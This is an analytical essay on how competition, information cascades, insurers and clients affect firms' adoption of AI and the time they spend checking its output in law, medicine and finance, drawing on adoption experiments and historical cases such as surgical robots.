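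For example, surgeons once routinely removed millions of children's tonsils, though no controlled studies had supported the practice. Most of the operations were unnecessary. In England in 1938, some regions did the operation at half the national rate and others at three times the national rate, and investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. This pattern is consistent with doctors copying their neighbours, though local training could also produce it.

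Cascades are easy to break because they rest on so little evidence. In one calculation with tests that are right 75% of the time, 1,000 people who see only each other's choices settle on the right one 81% of the time. If, on average, one of their test results is also made public, this rises to 86%, and with ten public results it reaches 98%. A few independent, published trials of an AI tool could do more good than thousands of firms' private impressions. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of three decades of this research, also stresses that watching others can help people pool what they know efficiently, so copying doesn't prove that people are wrong.

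### Bandwagons and conformity

Management scholars explain copying differently. In *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (1991), Abrahamson criticised most research on the spread of innovations for assuming that they benefit adopters, which made it hard to ask why inefficient ones spread too. In *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons* (1993), a mathematical model by Abrahamson and Rosenkopf, firms that haven't adopted feel more pressure as the number of adopters grows. Some fear looking different from other firms (institutional pressure), and others fear performing below average if the innovation turns out to be profitable (competitive pressure). In their simulations, most organisations can end up adopting something that most of them expect to lose money on.

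In a simplified example, ten firms consider a tool. One expects to gain 1 from it, and the others expect to lose 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9. Each adoption adds 1.1 to what every remaining firm thinks it would lose by not adopting. The firm that expects a gain adopts, which is just enough to move the firm that expected to lose 1. Two adoptions create pressure of 2.2, which moves the firm that expected to lose 2, and so on until all ten have the tool. But if the firm that expected to lose 1 had expected to lose 2 instead, nobody would have followed the first adopter. In the published model too, small differences between groups of firms can decide whether a bandwagon happens at all.

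Bandwagons of this kind may be harder to stop than informational cascades. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, which extends the 1993 model, finds that these bandwagons occur even when firms hear about others' unprofitable experiences. A bad trial result should end a cascade, because those firms are trying to find out whether the tool works, but it may not deter a firm that mainly fears being the only one without the tool.

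Pressure to conform can come from sources other than rivals. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argue that the main force making organisations alike had moved from the market to the state and the professions. They distinguish coercive pressure from those an organisation depends on, mimetic pressure to copy others when the future is uncertain, and normative pressure that spreads through professional training and staff who change jobs. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts their case of WNET, a public television station in New York that had lost government funding. It brought in consultants, who proposed a more top-down structure to make it look modern, and it ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

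The same pressures apply to AI. An American lawyer's duty to keep up with technology is normative pressure, and the British government's call for banks to adopt AI "at pace" is at least mildly coercive. If DiMaggio and Powell are right, some of the pressure that looks like competition would continue even if firms stopped competing. Limiting competition would then do little for checking. Professional bodies, however, could use their influence to spread good checks as well as new tools.

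### How review shrinks inside a firm

A firm can lose much of its checking without anyone deciding to end it. Direct evidence from law, medicine and finance is scarce, and the closest studies are about companies that build AI.

Competition can wear down checking by lowering prices. Suppose a contract once took a lawyer ten hours, and AI now drafts it in minutes but leaves three hours of checking. If the firm still charges for ten hours, it can easily afford the check. If a rival charges for three, the firm can match that price and still check properly. If another rival charges for one, a firm that matches it has to check in an hour or work at a loss. Clients can see the lower price but not the missing two hours of checking. In law, this is still mostly a prediction, since the 8am survey found few clients asking for price cuts.

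Time pressure can shorten review even if prices don't change. If drafting takes ten hours and review takes two, halving the review saves about 8% of the total time. If AI cuts the drafting to half an hour, halving the review saves 40%. The two-hour review is then most of the job and the obvious place to save time.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that once a company has automated most of its research, the remaining human steps delay the rest. It cites a report by Anthropic that sessions of its Claude model spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Companies lose the most by waiting when an early lead might become permanent. AI companies believe they could gain such a lead, but few law firms or hospitals could expect one, so the pressure on them should be weaker.

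*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study of AI developers, links competitive pressure to shorter timelines for ethical review. It warns that ethics teams without authority over operations may lose influence when competition is intense. A case study can show that haste and shorter reviews occurred together, but not how common the pattern is or whether the shorter reviews missed anything important. The point about authority also applies to the people who validate models at banks. Competition would be most likely to shorten their reviews through the regulators' exception for urgent business needs.

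Staff can bypass the checks by using tools the firm hasn't approved, so the firm doesn't know it has AI output to check. Employees also compete with each other, and someone whose colleagues finish twice as much work may not wait for approval. Strict testing before purchase can therefore reduce checking if it takes so long that staff stop waiting, as some staff in critical infrastructure did. Quickly approving a reasonably good tool for limited uses may lead to more checking than a long, thorough evaluation.

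Reviewers may also stop looking closely, and more accurate tools make this more likely. If 1% of drafts contain a serious error, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99% of the time and may not feel any worse at the job. Suppose an older tool made errors in 10% of drafts and reviewers caught 90% of them, so one bad draft in 100 reached a client. A newer tool makes errors in only 1% of drafts, but reviewers have relaxed and catch only 40% of them, so 0.6 bad drafts in 100 reach a client. If the firm uses the time it saves to produce three times as many drafts, 1.8 bad drafts reach clients for every one before. Each client is safer, but the firm causes more harm in total. Whether that is a net loss depends on how much good the extra drafts do.

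A reviewer who reads the AI's answer before forming an opinion is also rather like the second firm in a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest not telling a doctor who gives a second opinion what the first doctor said. Similarly, a hospital or law firm could ask a reviewer to redo a sample of the AI's tasks from scratch and compare the results. This takes longer than reading a finished draft, so it is probably among the first checks a firm drops when it is in a hurry.

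Over time, a firm may run short of people who can check AI's work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to invest less in human skills for tasks they think AI will soon take over. A law firm that stops training juniors to draft contracts saves money now, but in ten years it may have few partners who can spot a bad one. Experienced staff can also lose skills they no longer use, as may have happened to some doctors who do colonoscopies.

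### Evidence that would count against the view

The view fails if firms buy and test AI tools on the same timetable whether or not a competitor has adopted them, because then competition isn't shortening the tests.

Even if firms do react, comparing those with many rivals to those with few would show whether competition affects their checks. If hospitals with many competitors nearby test AI on their own patients as often as similar hospitals with none, that would count strongly against the view. The comparison would have to account for size, because small hospitals may lack the means to test AI whether or not they have rivals.

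Organisations that don't compete offer another test of whether competition is the cause. Vos expects judges to give in to time pressure, even though courts don't lose business to faster courts. If checking shrinks as quickly in courts and public agencies as in private firms, then heavy workloads are probably a better explanation than competition, and reducing competition would not restore the checks.

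Evidence that firms known to check carefully gain business, or that a single public error costs a firm more than it ever saved, could also undermine the view. In that case g would be small or negative and L would be large, so firms would have good commercial reasons to check and the dilemma would disappear. A few firms losing clients after an AI mistake wouldn't be enough evidence, because the game depends on the average loss and most errors may never become public.

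The most direct evidence would be the number of errors that reach clients. If firms under pressure spend less time on review but their clients suffer no more errors than before, they have made their checks more efficient. A low number of complaints would not establish this, since people also notice fewer errors when they check less. Someone independent would have to examine a random sample of finished work from firms that hurried and firms that didn't.

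## The case that careful firms can afford to wait

A firm that keeps its checks while its rivals drop theirs is in trouble only if those rivals can win and keep its clients before their own mistakes are discovered. Defenders of waiting doubt that this happens often in law, medicine or finance. They argue that licensing, liability, insurers and clients slow every firm's use of AI for serious work, so none gets far ahead. A firm that waits can also learn which tools are worth having, partly from what its rivals have paid to try.

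### Why high-stakes uses spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). Their examples of "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. AI methods can improve in months, but a firm still has to find a product that uses them, reorganise its work and learn where the product fails. Factory owners who only replaced steam engines with electric power gained little. The large gains took nearly 40 years because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines.

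Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most ran on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, because testers can't foresee every situation in which a complex model will be used. Their example is apparently the sepsis model that Sánchez describes, from the hospital records company Epic. It did well in testing partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. But hospitals had adopted the tool anyway, which makes the example awkward for their argument.

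In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor saw no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, even where regulation did not prevent it. That is harder to maintain now that 69% of the lawyers in the 8am survey use generative AI for work, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly. But many people in a profession can use AI without relying on it for much of their serious work. In a 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

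*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that an attacker who misuses AI can skip the slow work of changing an organisation. A junior lawyer with a chatbot on her phone can skip it too, so the account of slow adoption fits what firms do officially better than what their staff do.

Narayanan gave another reason for slow adoption in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If a tool that is right 70% of the time always succeeds at the same 70 tasks in every 100, a firm can give it those tasks. If it instead has a 30% chance of failing at any task, a person has to check everything. Narayanan concludes that an AI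 agent can, for now, be general-purpose, do high-stakes work or run without a person, but only two of the three at once, so a firm that wants all three has to wait.

He and Kapoor do not think people should approve every decision. In their 2025 essay, they predict that a firm that tries this will either start approving everything automatically or lose to a less safe rival, which is close to what critics of competition say. They favor cheaper controls, such as periodic audits, monitoring, and automatic stops when errors pass a set limit. Their confidence in careful firms therefore depends on how well these controls catch mistakes.

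### Races to the bottom and how they end

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition has often made industries less safe. American steamboat companies, mines, meatpackers and garment factories all neglected safety because customers and workers couldn't judge the danger and others bore most of the cost. This ended when regulation made companies pay for poor safety. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI races in some sectors but not others, and want each sector's regulator to deal with any race in that sector.

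They cite self-driving cars as evidence that careful firms can win. Waymo expanded cautiously, had the best safety results and led the market. Cruise expanded faster, had worse results and lost its licence. Uber, known for a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was also aggressive, and in 2025 they could not yet tell how that would affect the company. They believe that safety caused much of these firms' success or failure. But four companies are a small sample, and Waymo had a rich parent, Google's owner Alphabet, that could fund a slow expansion. Cruise fell behind in large part because regulators stopped it, which is better evidence for strong licensing than for relying on the market.

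Their counter-example is social media, where TikTok put pressure on its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. People can usually trace a car crash to the car, but they still argue about whether an algorithm harmed anyone. Errors in professional work also vary in how easy they are to trace. Anyone can check whether a citation is fabricated and see who signed the brief. But if a credit model refuses the wrong customers, or an ambient scribe leaves a symptom out of a note, nobody may ever connect the harm to the software. Careful firms should therefore fare better against careless ones in work where errors are easy to trace.

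### What a firm gains by waiting

Suppose an AI system costs 100 and is equally likely to be worth 150 or 60 to a firm. If the firm buys it now, it gains 50 or loses 40, an average gain of 5. If the firm can learn the true value by waiting a year, it will buy only if the system is worth 150. It then gains 50 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average gain of 25. Buying now is profitable on average, but waiting is worth 20 more because it avoids a loss of 40 half the time.

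Waiting is therefore better unless the firm loses more than 20 on average from the delay. If delay hurts the firm only when the system turns out to be good, the loss in that case has to exceed 40 for adopting now to be better.

The advantage shrinks quickly when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Average gain from buying now | Average gain from waiting | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
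| Equal chance of a good or bad system | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| 80% chance that the system is good | 32 | 40 | 8 |
| The firm can return a bad system and recover 80 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| What the firm learns by waiting is right only 70% of the time | 5 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| The firm learns nothing by waiting | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The Swedish regions that adopted AI screening after the MASAI trial's interim results were probably closer to the 80% case, since they already had good evidence and less to gain from waiting longer. A firm that rents software by the month is closer to the case where it can return a bad system, though it can't recover the time it spent reorganising its work or the skills its staff have lost.

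The last two rows are the biggest problem for defenders of waiting. Firms seldom see the results of their rivals' tests, and if every firm waits for the others to go first, nobody learns anything. A trial is often better than either buying at once or waiting. If the firm can find out the system's true value by spending 10 to test it on closed files, it averages 25 − 10 = 15, three times what it would get by buying at once.

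These calculations include only the firm's own money. If a bad system would also cost clients 30, waiting saves them 15 on average, but the firm has no reason to count that saving. A hospital's budget also leaves out what patients lose when the hospital delays a good tool.

### When a rival can get there first

Those who urge speed reply that the opportunity may be gone in a year. To see when they are right, suppose two firms are considering the system. If it proves good, a firm that bought it a year before its rival permanently takes business worth S from that rival. If both wait, each averages 25. If only one buys now, it averages 5 + S/2 and its rival averages 25 − S/2.

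If both firms wait, they average 25 each. Buying early while the other firm waits beats that only if S is more than 40. At S = 30 the early buyer averages 20, so it would have done better to wait. At S = 50 it averages 30 and the firm that waited averages nothing, so both firms buy at once and average 5 each. Economists call this preemption, which means acting early to stop a rival from getting there first.

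Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, worked out how far such a race goes when the cost of a technology falls over time. In a simplified example, the price of a tool falls by 5 a month, two firms plan to buy it in month 10, and the first to buy will take business worth 20 from the other. Firm A realises that it can buy in month 9, pay 5 more and gain 20. Firm B expects this and plans to buy in month 8. Each firm keeps choosing an earlier date because the first to buy gains 20 and the other loses 20, which makes going first worth 40 more than going second. They stop at month 2, when buying eight months early costs an extra 40, as much as going first is worth.

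The firm that buys in month 2 gains 20 but pays 40 extra, so it ends up 20 worse off than if both had waited until month 10. Its rival loses business worth 20, so it is also 20 worse off. The race has used up the whole value of the lead. But if the lead were worth less than 5, both firms would wait. Fudenberg and Tirole likewise found that late adoption by both firms can be stable when the gain from going first is small enough.

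Steven Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2002) studies markets in which each firm's investment adds to supply and lowers the price, so a firm that waits finds part of the demand already met. As the number of rivals grows, firms invest when a project will do little better than break even, and the option to wait loses nearly all its value.

Preemption is therefore a good reason to hurry only where an early lead lasts after rivals buy the same tool. Algorithmic trading is the clearest case in finance, since the fastest trader can take a profit before others reach it. Lending is a partial case. A bank that judges borrowers better can offer the safest ones a lower rate and leave slower banks with the riskier ones, but the slower banks stop losing safe borrowers once their own models improve.

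Litigation creates pressure to match rivals but offers little lasting reward for going first. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, point out that winning a case depends on doing better than the other side. If AI lets one side file more motions, the other has to answer them and can usually buy similar software, so both may do more work for the same result. Digital documents seem to have had this effect, though the evidence that they did is thin. They made searching easier, but the average yearly cost of major litigation at the largest American companies rose from $66 million to $115 million between 2000 and 2008. Work without an opponent, such as planning an estate, doesn't create this pressure.

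In most other legal work, a new tool is unlikely to win many clients quickly. Clients find it hard to judge legal advice even after they receive it, so they rely on signs of quality such as where a lawyer studied. Licensing also keeps out many rivals who might take the market. American states forbid people without a licence to give legal advice, and most restrict who may share in legal fees. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has faced lawsuits under these rules since 2011 and has had to change its business. The people harmed by these rules are often those who have no lawyer. More than 70% of Americans sued over debts lose because they never respond, and AI could help many of them fill in the response form.

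Hospitals probably face even less risk of preemption. A better ambient scribe at one hospital is unlikely to make patients leave another for good, and a hospital that waits can buy the same scribe next year.

### Insurers as a brake

Insurers could do a lot to slow careless firms. Professional liability insurance, also called malpractice or errors-and-omissions cover in the US, pays when a client sues over bad work. English solicitors must have at least £2 million of cover, or £3 million if their firm is a company, so an insurer's refusal to cover a firm could threaten its survival.

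Whether insurance encourages checking depends on how insurers set premiums. Suppose a firm's AI errors cost $10,000 a year if it doesn't check and $2,000 if it does, and checking costs $5,000. Without insurance, the firm checks, because spending $5,000 avoids $8,000 in losses. If an insurer pays every claim and charges the same premium either way, the firm saves $5,000 by not checking, which economists call moral hazard. If the insurer charges $8,000 more to firms that don't check, the firm saves $3,000 by checking.

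An insurer can also refuse to cover any claims involving AI at all. A firm that can pay those claims itself then has a reason to check the AI's work, but if a firm can't pay them, its clients may get nothing.

The exclusions that have attracted the most attention apply to general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard policy wording. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), they let insurers refuse claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. One removes cover only for the last of these, and another applies to a company's products and finished work. In July a Verisk executive who had helped write the exclusions did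 not know how many insurers were using them.

An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), warns that banks may have lost insurance cover they thought they had for AI. The warning is probably too broad, because bad legal advice or a bad credit model usually causes only financial loss, which general liability insurance seldom covers anyway.

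Exclusions in professional policies matter more. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for policies covering professional errors and company directors. It removes cover for any use of AI, failure to spot AI content from somebody else, and claims about the firm's own AI rules. Such wording gives firms a strong reason not to use AI, but it doesn't reward careful use, because a firm that checks everything loses the same cover as a careless one.

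So far, few insurers seem to have added sweeping AI exclusions. Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* reported in May 2026 that brokers had seen them on some policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities, but that they were not widespread. One underwriter had seen none in financial services, where insurers were still asking whether AI output reached customers. Most professional policies didn't mention AI, so insurers could end up paying for AI errors as they would for other errors. One broker said that insurers didn't want to damage long relationships by adding broad exclusions.

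Gallagher, an insurance broker, tells law firms in *AI in the Practice* that insurers are instead beginning to ask about AI on renewal forms and increasingly treat the lack of a written policy as a risk factor. But a policy is easy to write and doesn't show that anybody follows it. American Banker's contributor similarly says that many banks have an AI committee and a list of approved tools but couldn't prove that staff keep to the list.

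The law firm Browne Jacobson suggests better questions in *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, such as what validation and monitoring a firm will use. It also warns that a firm could lose its cover without noticing if it accepts an AI seller's standard contract. Most AI sellers limit their own liability, and many British professional policies exclude cases in which a firm has signed away its right to recover money from others.

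If anything, English insurers are asking law firms for less information. Maria Shahid reported in the Law Gazette in 2026 that most now accept short forms from solicitors, and that those who ask about AI want only a summary. Insurers are competing for law firms, and the average cost of the basic layer of cover fell 11% as a share of firms' fee income in 2025/26. An insurer that demanded proof of checking could lose the firm to another that accepted a short summary. The competitive pressure that may weaken checking in law firms therefore also affects the insurers who are supposed to make firms keep checking.

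American figures also don't suggest that insurers are charging more specifically for careless AI use. Brown & Brown's *2026 Market Trends* describes rates per lawyer as largely flat. Bolivar's *AI claims reach legal malpractice market* reports on a survey by the broker EPIC of 13 insurers that together cover more than 80% of America's 200 largest law firms. Seven had seen more AI-related claims in the past year, and most planned to raise rates in 2026. But 11 also had materially higher legal costs, and conflicts of interest remained the leading cause of claims.

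Insurance may even speed adoption. The Law Gazette quotes a broker at Lockton who says the vast majority of insurers want law firms to embrace AI. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 firms, using a language model to make their decisions. Making insurance available raised the share of firms that ended up using AI from 75% to 84% and cut the average number of bankruptcies from 4.3 to 1.3. But the simulation held moral hazard constant, so it can't show whether insured firms would check less.

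Insurers are more likely to penalise carelessness after a claim. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) explains that an insurer might argue that a lawyer who relied on unchecked AI output never provided a "professional service", and so has no cover. A wrong answer on an application form, where the questions are often vague, can also lead an insurer to refuse a claim or cancel the policy, as Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* points out. These threats can make firms more careful only if firms know about them before they make a claim. Frank Maher, a solicitor whom Shahid quotes, expects insurers to seek AI exclusions eventually, as they did for cyber risks. If he is right, insurance will put more pressure on firms to be careful only after claims have mounted.

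### Clients as a brake

Corporate clients can restrict their lawyers' use of AI by contract. A sample policy from the Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, tells the lawyer in charge of a matter to check for such limits before using any AI tool, and lets clients opt out of having AI process their data. *AI and Your Existing Contracts* quotes the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton as calling these limits on use the biggest challenge businesses face with AI in 2026. Many of the clauses date from 2023 and 2024, before firms had business versions of the tools.

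However, outright bans by clients seem to be rare. Everlaw's *Generative AI’s Growing Strategic Value for Corporate Law Departments*, a 2025 survey of 657 in-house legal staff in 30 countries, found that 1% of their departments forbade outside law firms to use generative AI. Another 80% neither encouraged nor required it, and most of the rest encouraged it. Everlaw sells AI software to lawyers, but reporting that most clients are indifferent is unlikely to help its sales. The survey covered bans rather than limits on confidential data, so it doesn't contradict Debevoise.

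Everlaw also says companies are rapidly removing their own bans on AI. Among American respondents with no plans to use AI, the share who cited company policy as the reason fell from 29% to 9% in a year. Every 2025 percentage for that group is a multiple of one-eleventh, so the group probably had 11 people that year.

The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, ran a survey with Everlaw in which 59% of respondents didn't know whether their law firms used AI on their work. Clients who don't know this can't reward a firm for adopting AI early, which helps the case for waiting, but they can't reward it for checking either. *The Transparency Gap*, published in the association's *ACC Docket*, urges clients to write disclosure and quality checks into their instructions to law firms, and to demand lower bills when AI halves the time a task takes.

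Those two demands can conflict. Among respondents who had seen no savings from their law firms' use of AI, 48% blamed the amount of human oversight it still needed. Of all respondents, 61% expected to push for changes in how firms deliver and price their work. If they push mainly on price, the hours a firm spends checking will be among the first they question.

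## Whether firms adopt because their rivals do

Firms that buy the same tool in the same year may be copying each other, or they may be responding separately to the same news, price cut or sales campaign. Adoption figures look the same either way. Researchers can test for copying by telling a random selection of firms something true about their rivals and seeing whether those firms change their plans. Economists have done this with AI in two large experiments, and the results at first seem to conflict.

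### The European Central Bank experiment

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, ran their experiment within a regular survey that the European Central Bank conducts with the European Commission. Interviewers questioned a senior executive at each firm, mostly by telephone. Of the 5,067 firms that took part, 3,316 in twelve countries answered every question the researchers needed. More than half had fewer than 15 employees.

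Each executive first guessed what percentage of similar firms, meaning those in the same country, sector and size class, had invested in AI by June 2025, and then made the same guess for Germany, France and Italy. The interviewer told a random half of the executives the actual figures, calculated from an earlier round of the survey. Everyone then forecast how many similar firms would invest in AI over the next 12 months and what share of their own firm's investment would go to AI.

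Most executives underestimated AI investment by similar firms. On average, their guesses were 14 percentage points too low for firms in their own country and 7 points too low for firms in the three large countries. In a summary for the bank's own edition, Baumann and colleagues put the gap at more than 20 points, while Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports about 18. These larger figures may be the average size of all errors, whether the guess was too high or too low. Some executives may also have been less wrong than they appeared, because the actual investment figures were estimates based on an average of 56 firms per group, and on only three firms in the smallest group.

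| | Firms not given the figures | Firms given the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of similar firms at home that will invest in AI | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Expected share of similar firms in Germany, France and Italy that will invest | 28.2% | 31.5% |
| Share of the firm's own investment planned for AI | 8.33% | 10.13% |

The firms that were told the truth about their rivals planned to devote 1.8 percentage points more of their investment to AI, an increase of more than a fifth (p < 0.001). The increase was concentrated among firms that had underestimated their rivals most.

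Interviewers gave the domestic and foreign figures together, so the researchers had to work out which one mattered. If two firms are right about foreign firms but guess 20 points too low about domestic ones, and only one of them is told the true figures, any later difference between their plans should come from the domestic figure. A similar pair that is wrong only about foreign firms would isolate the effect of the foreign figure. Baumann and colleagues used a statistical model that combines such comparisons across the whole sample.

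When a firm expects one more percentage point of similar domestic firms to invest in AI, it plans to devote an estimated 0.57 percentage points more of its own investment to AI. The estimate for foreign firms was −0.22, which could easily be zero (p = 0.16). Together, the two estimates roughly reproduce the overall effect, since 0.57 × 4.3 − 0.22 × 3.3 is about 1.7.

A response of 0.57 is large. If a firm came to expect 40% of its domestic peers to invest instead of 30%, it would raise AI's share of its own investment by 5.7 points, when the typical firm planned a share of about 8%. But the estimate gives most weight to firms that were badly wrong about their rivals and believed the correction. A large law firm that follows its competitors closely would learn less from such a correction.

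The news had no clear effect on whether firms invested in AI at all. Among firms that didn't hear the figures, 78% already planned to invest, which left little room for an increase. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rivals affect how much firms spend on AI than that rivals make them start.

The researchers measured intentions, which executives stated in the same interview where they heard the news about their rivals. Some may have named a higher figure because it seemed to be the expected answer. This is less likely because the executives didn't respond to the figure for foreign firms, and one who wanted to please the interviewer would probably have reacted to both figures. The survey left out banks and other financial firms, and the results don't separate law firms or clinics from other services. The researchers also didn't ask about checking, and a firm that raises its AI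 budget because of its rivals could spend the extra money on testing.

### Fear of rivals or learning from them

A firm may follow its rivals in adopting AI because it fears falling behind, or because their adoption suggests that the technology works. The difference matters for checking, because published test results may do little to reassure a firm that fears losing business. Such a firm needs some assurance that its rivals have to test their tools too.

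Baumann and colleagues compared markets to try to separate learning from similar firms and fear of rivals as motives for adopting AI. A firm with no competitors could still learn from similar firms elsewhere, but it would have no rival to fear. If fear matters, firms should respond more where competition is stronger. They measured competition partly by concentration, the extent to which a few firms dominate sales in a market. The figures below show how much a firm raises AI's planned share of its investment for each one-point change in its belief about domestic peers.

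| Firms probably more exposed to domestic rivals | Response | Firms probably less exposed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| In less concentrated markets | 0.80* | In more concentrated markets | 0.42 |
| With lower sales | 0.84* | With higher sales | 0.43 |
| In sectors that trade little across borders | 0.68 | In sectors that trade more | 0.47* |
| That export less | 0.71* | That export more | 0.49 |

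*The information changed beliefs too little in this group for a reliable estimate.

All four comparisons fit the idea that firms fear their rivals, but one of the two results in each is unreliable. The comparisons also overlap, because small firms are likely to export little. Small firms may have less information of their own about AI, so they would have more to learn from other firms' choices. The interviewers introduced the figures as information about "potential competitors", which may have made the executives think about rivalry.

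Competition and learning could each explain the weak response to foreign firms. Foreign firms are less likely to take a firm's customers, and they also work under different laws and customs, so a firm learns less from their experience.

### The Italian experiment

Three of the same economists had already run a similar experiment with the Bank of Italy, reported in *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025). It used the bank's annual survey of firms with at least 20 employees, carried out between February and May 2025. About 3,080 firms guessed what share of similar firms used robots or AI. Their guesses were 24.6 percentage points too low on average, and 93% of the firms underestimated. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the firms the true figure, then asked every firm whether it planned to use each technology by 2027.

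| Technology | Firms planning to use it, without the true figure | Change among firms given the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 37.6% | +6.7 points |
| Predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifies data | 48.1% | +2.1 points |
| Generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 points |

Only the change for robots was statistically significant (p = 0.029). For each additional percentage point of rivals that a firm expected to adopt advanced technology, its chance of planning to use robots rose by 0.70 percentage points. The two AI results were close to zero, but increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI were still plausible, so Cullen and colleagues don't claim that rivals had no influence on AI plans.

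Testing three technologies raises the chance that at least one result is a fluke, and the result for robots (p = 0.029) is not significant after the usual correction for this. But the evidence was stronger among the firms that had underestimated their rivals most, where the increase was 11.2 points (p = 0.001).

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The Italian firms said whether they would use AI, while the firms in the later experiment said how much of their investment would go to it. Neither experiment found a clear effect on whether firms would use or invest in AI at all. An Italian firm that already planned to use AI might have decided to spend more on it after hearing about its rivals, but its answer would not have shown this.

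The Italian firms also received a single figure for AI and robots combined, so a factory manager who learned that many similar firms used "robotics and/or artificial intelligence" could reasonably have thought mainly of robots. As a further explanation, Cullen and colleagues note that Italian firms with robots mostly used them extensively, while firms with AI were mostly experimenting. A rival's experiment is weaker evidence that a technology works than extensive use would be, and it is less of a threat.

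If that is right, the response to rivals' AI should grow as firms start to rely on it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* predicts this for generative AI. The European experiment did find a response, and it ran some months after the Italian one, from 19 November to 15 December 2025 according to its registration, *Innovation Across Borders*. But the two experiments differed in their firms, countries and questions, so comparing them isn't a proper test of the prediction.

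The experiments also give mixed evidence on whether firms adopt out of fear of their rivals. In Italy, the effect on robot plans was somewhat larger in more concentrated markets and among firms with high profit margins, the opposite of what one would expect if fear were the motive. These differences could be chance, and Cullen and colleagues conclude only that fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Sparks Tech Adoption?* overstates the evidence by describing fear of falling behind as a strong motive for spending on robots.

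A German experiment partly answers the objection that people don't always do what they say they will. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff gave randomly chosen firms information about AI's productivity gains and about adoption in their industry, then followed them over time. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who received the information had a lot of authority over decisions. Menkhoff links this to a higher opinion of AI's productivity, which is closer to learning than to fear. Firms that already used AI also cut their prices after learning about competitors' adoption. The argument that competition reduces the time available for review starts with such price cuts, but Menkhoff's result doesn't show that any firm went on to check less.

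### Hospitals and surgical robots

Hospitals faced similar pressure in the 2000s to buy the da Vinci surgical robot, which a surgeon controls from a console. Each machine cost between $1 million and $2.5 million, and its most common early use was removing cancerous prostates.

Li, Gail and colleagues (2014), in *Are hospitals "keeping up with the Joneses"?*, tracked which of 554 hospitals in seven American states acquired a robot, and when. By the end of 2008, 24% had one. In a model of adoption over time that allowed for each hospital's size, location, number of operations and whether it taught medical students, a hospital's odds of getting a robot were about 70% higher if its nearest neighbour already had one. The estimate was imprecise, and a much smaller effect would also fit the data.

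Similar adoption by neighbouring hospitals is weaker evidence of copying than an experiment would provide, because those hospitals may serve equally wealthy patients, hire surgeons from the same training programmes and deal with the same sales representative. But hospitals did have a commercial reason to copy. *The association between diffusion of the surgical robot and radical prostatectomy rates* (Makarov and colleagues, 2011) found that between 2001 and 2005 the number of prostate removals rose at hospitals that had acquired a robot and fell slightly at those that hadn't.

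Hospitals bought surgical robots before any large randomised trial had tested whether patients did better with them. Yaxley and colleagues (2016) later assigned 326 men in Brisbane to robotic or open surgery in *Robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy versus open radical retropubic prostatectomy*. Men who had robotic surgery lost less blood and went home sooner, but the two groups had similar urinary and sexual function after 12 weeks. A different surgeon performed each type of operation, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of the robot from that of the surgeon.

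Ramirez and colleagues (2018), in *Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer*, randomly assigned 631 women with cervical cancer to open surgery or to surgery through small incisions. After three years, 97.1% of the open-surgery group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 91.2% of the small-incision group. Surgeons used a robot in only about one in six of the small-incision operations, so the trial is better evidence about that approach than about robots. But robots had helped to spread the approach, and many hospitals had been using it for years before they learned of the danger.

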